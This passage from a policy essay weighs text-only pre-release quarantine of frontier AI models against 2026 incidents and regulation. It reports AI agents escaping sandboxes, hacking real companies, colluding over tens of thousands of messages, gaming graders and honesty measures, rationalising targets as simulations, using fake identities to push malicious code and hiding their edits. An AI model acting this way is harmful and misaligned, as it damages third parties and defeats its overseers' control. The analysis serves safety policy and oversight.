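OpenAI released GPT-5 with some known weaknesses. FAR.AI had spent 80 hours trying to get around GPT-5's biological safeguards and found several partial vulnerabilities. OpenAI planned to strengthen the system after release. The most visible trouble after release was the protest over GPT-4o's removal, which no test of GPT-5 alone would have predicted. Some of the testing also came much later. OpenAI added its measurements of how well monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning to the system card in April 2026, more than eight months after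 the release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-5 was a modest step beyond earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview was closer to the older meaning of "GPT-5-class", since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as a larger jump in abilities than most earlier releases. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Anthropic wanted to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own computer systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

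Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April Anthropic decided not to release it generally. It let a limited group of partners, such as organisations that maintain important software, use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic had never published a system card for a model it was withholding, and its safety policy didn't require it to withhold this one.

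Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but warned that the model's rare misbehaviour could be very serious because the model was so skilled. In one case, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape its sandbox and contact a researcher. The model did both, then published details of what it had done without being asked to.

The escape is mainly evidence of skill, because the model was following an instruction. Publishing the details is more worrying, because it could have shown other people how to do the same. Evaluators in a slow chat could have asked the model how it would leave a sandbox, but they couldn't have discovered that it would publish the details, because a chat model has nowhere to publish them.

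Testing the model through chat would probably also have given Anthropic weaker grounds for withholding it. Evaluators could have pasted in parts of a browser's code and asked for flaws, and a few good answers would have been alarming. But they could find out whether the model could turn a flaw into a working attack on its own only by letting it try.

One warning sign did appear in the model's writing. In February, during training, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in replies and code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to score better on a measure of honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training to remove these habits, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A careful reader of a slow chat could notice either habit, although fifty-word replies leave little room for caveats.

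### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that require an agent to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. It had no direct access to the internet but could install software through an internal company service. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

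The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) separately disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

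OpenAI later invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had unsolvable problems and were looking for a way to trick the scoring program into passing them.

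Most of the agents had already obtained the test's secret answers by cheating. They had read that the scoring program would also check how they found the answers, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to find a way around that check. The continued attacks gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program didn't make the check.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part and left. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

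OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the internal service, but the people who dealt with the crash didn't understand what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

A rule that pre-release studies must use slow chat would not have covered this test, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents had also started leaving each other messages on 12 May, during training. To prevent all of this, OpenAI would have had to remove tools from training and from every internal test, which would mean giving up on training agents.

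OpenAI had another accident the same summer as the Hugging Face attack. The day before announcing its role in the attack, the company said it had paused a pre-release model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the access.

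All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on.
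- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to go further. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation. It counted the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged the environment.
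- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The behaviour appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even if slow chat could have revealed it at that rate, five evaluators holding a total of 2,000 conversations would have had only an 8% chance of seeing it at least once. But the model's tendency to behave this way may be much higher than that rate suggests, because few of the runs gave it an open connection and a target it couldn't reach.

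Meta had a similar accident, also in a test run by Irregular. According to Meta's statement, quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration gave one of its models internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to Meta's chief executive about the incident, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta also confirmed the accident to Fortune (2026) but gave few details, so it's unclear whether the model recognised that its target was real.

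The evidence about Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is weaker. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox designed by AISI. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that the model didn't break into anyone else's systems. The test may not have taken place before release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the release date as 16 July, and Frontier Security reported the escape after that.

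### A test with the internet open on purpose

UK AISI also had an accident in late July, which it described in its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models, with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, which meant they didn't need to escape from anything.

In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 is far higher than the one in Anthropic's review. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on how much opportunity the test gives it.

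In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the ten runs, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

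This accident is the hardest for defenders of slow chat, because the model's main tool was text. A text-only channel would have kept its messages from strangers, but evaluators would still have read what it wrote. They would at least have known that an AI wrote it, whereas the maintainer had to work out whether several apparently separate people were real.

### Faulty tests, or models that should have stopped

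One explanation for these accidents is that people set the tests up badly. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, attributed them to "basically human error". Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved the same faulty environment as Anthropic's and was not a sandbox escape. Anthropic initially called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told to break into something and falsely assured that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

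The other explanation is that the models carried on when they should have stopped. Anthropic gave this more weight a month after its first report, when it still blamed poor operational security but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reported researchers' view that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

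Bad configuration explains how the Claude and Meta models reached real companies. It explains less about OpenAI's agents, which got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It also doesn't explain why some models stopped while others didn't. Anthropic's internal model had the same false assurance as Opus 4.7 but eventually stopped, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join an attack that hundreds of others joined. In a number of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

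The models' behavior still depended on test conditions and training. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

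The models' behaviour matters more to a release decision than who caused the accident, because a developer needs to know what its model does when customers make the same mistakes. Customers will also leave connections open, set impossible tasks and give misleading instructions, and they will usually have less security expertise than Irregular or AISI.

### What a text-only channel would have changed

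The table gives the likely effect of a text-only channel in each case. It leaves out Moonshot's, since too little is known about it.

| Case | Would text-only have prevented the harm? | Would the lesson have been missed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | There was no reported harm to prevent | Partly: chat could reveal jailbreaks and flattery, but not hacking skill |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Mostly: chat might have hinted at its skill, but not at the unrequested publication |
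| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, if the rule had covered internal tests and training | Almost entirely |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Yes | Almost entirely |
| Meta | Yes | Probably, though few details are public |
| AISI | Yes, for the people outside the test | Partly: evaluators could have played the maintainer |

Text-only chat would have prevented these accidents because every one needed a connection to other computers. Simpler precautions might also have prevented some of them. OpenAI says that the software it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have found the open connection by checking before the tests began. Both companies made these claims in hindsight, while explaining their own failures. Unlike these precautions, a text-only channel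 doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

Evaluators could try to recover some of the lost lessons by acting as the computer themselves, typing back an invented result for each of the model's commands. A second AI model did much the same in OpenAI's simulated coding sessions. In a day, at one command every few minutes, a person could get through a short scenario, such as one in which a network turns out to belong to a real company.

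Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour hard to interpret. A model might have continued the attack because it correctly worked out that nothing was real, or stopped because it suspected a test. Even in the accidents, where the targets were real, Anthropic and AISI are still unsure how far the models knew this. An evaluator's invented network would be much less convincing, so an attack on it would be only weak evidence of what the model would do to a real one.

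Testers could still use slow chat for the first step of one precaution that followed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in a sandbox before the main tests. The model first examines a description of how the sandbox is set up. The testers then let it try to escape, without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable. It asks them to write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first remains a clear instruction even if someone has left a connection open.

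## Whether the study would come early enough and last long enough

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for at least five weeks when the company decided, in April 2026, not to release it generally. A slow-chat study could have finished before any release date and still have started after staff had begun using the model, because requiring a study before public release doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally in the meantime.

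### Harm that comes before release

Cars and toys are tested for safety before sale because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI, by contrast, can endanger the public while only its developer has it. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model in secret. A misaligned model working as an agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company.

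Slow chat does not protect against theft. It would prevent the other two harms, but only if the study started before anyone else at the company got access. METR asked developers to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary, but not sufficient.

By October 2026 the British government's testers at AISI held a similar view. Their *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had gone further in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that a smart misaligned model would already do harm in training or in internal tests, as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If he is right, a study that waits for training to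 finish may begin too late.

### What chat-only would mean inside the company

To close the gap, the developer would have to apply the text-only condition to its own staff from the last day of training. Only the evaluators would talk to the new model. Engineers couldn't use it to write code, researchers couldn't have it run experiments, and nobody could train another model on its output.

Even this would not cover training, during which developers now let models practise with tools. Evaluators could chat with unfinished versions at set points during it, but the developer would have to either pause an expensive training run while the evaluators worked or let it continue and accept that their findings described an older version.

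Anthropic has held models back from its own staff, though it held back Mythos Preview for only a day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company has since postponed the full internal deployment of one of its most advanced models.

An AI company would lose much more work from a ban on internal use now than it would have in 2023. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, AI models write 80% of Anthropic's code, and its typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. But staff could still use the previous model during the study, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over it. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, a 30-day ban would lose the company six days' worth of work. If it would double their speed, the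 company would lose 30 days' worth. The company would therefore lose the most work when the new model is a large improvement, which is also when a study is most needed.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months testing and adjusting it, and released it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers less than a week with its next models. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only two months into the testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work quicker, which is probably true, but automated tests wouldn't speed up a study that depends on people typing.

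Not all access was short, since METR had four weeks with GPT-5 later that year. But in July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days of access instead of the weeks they used to get. Several often had to share one connection with a cap on its use, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had. A slow chat sends so few messages that the cap would hardly matter, but having only days to run it would still be a problem.

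The table shows what five slow-chat evaluators, each holding 20 conversations a day, could do in periods like these. The last column gives the highest rate of serious failure consistent with observing none, at 95% confidence.

| Length of study | Comparable case | Conversations | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | Anthropic's review before internal use of Mythos Preview | 100 | 1 in 33 |
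| Three working days | The "days" some testers described in 2026 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Four weeks | METR's access to GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1 in 670 |
| Six months | OpenAI's work on GPT-4 | 13,000 | 1 in 4,300 |

A study of a few days would find only common failures, and even a six-month study could miss rare ones. A longer study also gives the model more time to influence its evaluators. The best reason for a longer study is that people can follow up on what they find, which is hard to do in three days. They can repeat an odd exchange in fresh chats, bring in a specialist, and test again after the developer has changed the model.

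### What a delay costs and what it can buy

METR estimates that the length of the tasks leading models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If rivals keep up that pace, their models will complete tasks about 1.2 times as long after a one-month study, and 2.8 times as long after a six-month study. A leading model held back for six months would probably lose its lead before release.

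In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that delays put them at a competitive disadvantage.

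Anthropic used the time to move technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved, and more than a hundred others were following. Amodei also said the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those are the company's own figures, and a count of issues reveals little about how serious they were. Still, better security helps protect against theft, which slow chat does not. Noahpinion, an economics blog, lists other precautions that slower development could allow time for, such as tighter security around biological laboratories.

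A chat study wouldn't produce these benefits by itself. If the security team's work doesn't change during the study, the developer gains only what the five evaluators learn. It would gain more by using the same weeks to strengthen the sandbox that the model will enter next.

### Amodei's waiting period

That November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different kind of quarantine in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years. Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its successor without human help or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible.

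He suggested a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones could be used to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and may lengthen it.

The waiting period is less restrictive than slow chat, since staff could presumably still use the model for other work, with tools, and the company could sell it. But the rule also covers internal research, which a study tied only to public release does not. The two would combine well, since evaluators could chat with the model during part of the wait. Fourteen days would give the five evaluators about 1,000 conversations, and sixty to ninety days would give them between 4,300 and 6,400. The longer period would be enough to find something like the abilities that GPT-4's testers took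 two months to find, if chat could reveal them at all.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that we are six generations away from a model that nobody can stop. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that model by 84 days, and waiting 90 days would delay it by about a year and a half. This calculation assumes that no research continues during the waits, so the real delay would be shorter. It also leaves out what people might learn in that time, and the possibility that a bad result would lead a developer to stop. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will too. He would prefer to stop without waiting for rivals to agree.

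### Who could require or check it

No American federal law required a quarantine in early December 2026. The closest measure was an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials met the August deadline for finishing the testing framework the order called for. The framework covers only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and developers choose whether to take part.

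The government keeps the tests classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials then ask its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected partners, though the testing could be much shorter. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes, and proposes having federally funded research centres that take no money from developers do the assessment.

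Slow chat would fit poorly into such a framework. Hacking is one of the hardest abilities to measure through conversation, and the order's tests don't cover manipulation or dishonesty, which evaluators can look for in chat.

The order is formally voluntary, but the White House has had a say in who sees new models. In September it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share theirs with AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) cites a senior official who told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had released the models in question on 22 September, so British testers may have missed the whole period before release. AISI has since published results on newer models from both companies, so the dispute did not exclude it permanently.

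AISI had no legal power to insist. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The others include weak controls on training and on internal use before release, and no power to halt a deployment. AISI says it wants to contribute to shared standards and is not seeking to impose requirements.

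Three proposals before the US Congress would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. A regulator could make a slow-chat study a condition of approval, but approval for release comes late if staff are already using the model.
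- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could check internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, in which time the length of tasks models can complete would grow about 23-fold if it kept doubling every four months.
- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

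A California law, SB 53, already relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. This approach could expose a company that promised a month of chat and held only a week, but the company would have to make the promise first. Outside checks may soon become more common anyway, because a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

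### Objections to waiting

Competition is the usual argument against any delay. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic alone stopped training while competitors continued. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, would never agree to one.

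Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's call for one in September, but praising an essay did not commit them to anything. Anthropic chose 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants a law to require, which suggests that competition still matters a great deal. A legal requirement would remove most of the disadvantage among American companies, but it would not cover Chinese developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain those developers and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument is more convincing for a study lasting a month than for one lasting half a year.

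Who sets the length of the study also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. A waiting rule that applies equally to all companies would tend to preserve that lead. This is a reason to have a public body set the rule, but not an objection to the rule itself.

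Limits on a model's use are harder to enforce inside a company than at release, because outsiders can see a product launch but not an engineer using a model at work. Amodei's waiting period would also require somebody to decide whether fixing a data-filtering program counts as improving the next model. A chat-only rule is easier to check. Five evaluators would receive about 800,000 words in a month, or a little over a million tokens. Even if the model wrote 130 tokens of hidden reasoning for each one they saw, the total would be about 140 million. An auditor with trustworthy computer logs could compare that total with the model's output, which everyday use by the company's programmers would push noticeably higher. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun such an arrangement.

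A delay also has a downside for users. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a slowdown answer that progress would still be quick. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Dean Ball describes the slowdown he has in mind as temporary, with a pace still much faster than today's. During a month of slow chat, people could also keep using the previous model, so for most purposes they would lose little.

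The loss could be larger in computer security. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did, and a month of chat would have left those flaws open a month longer. If a rival's model with similar skills is already public, attackers may use it to exploit such flaws during that month. But then people have also seen what such a model can do, so the developer has less reason to quarantine its own.
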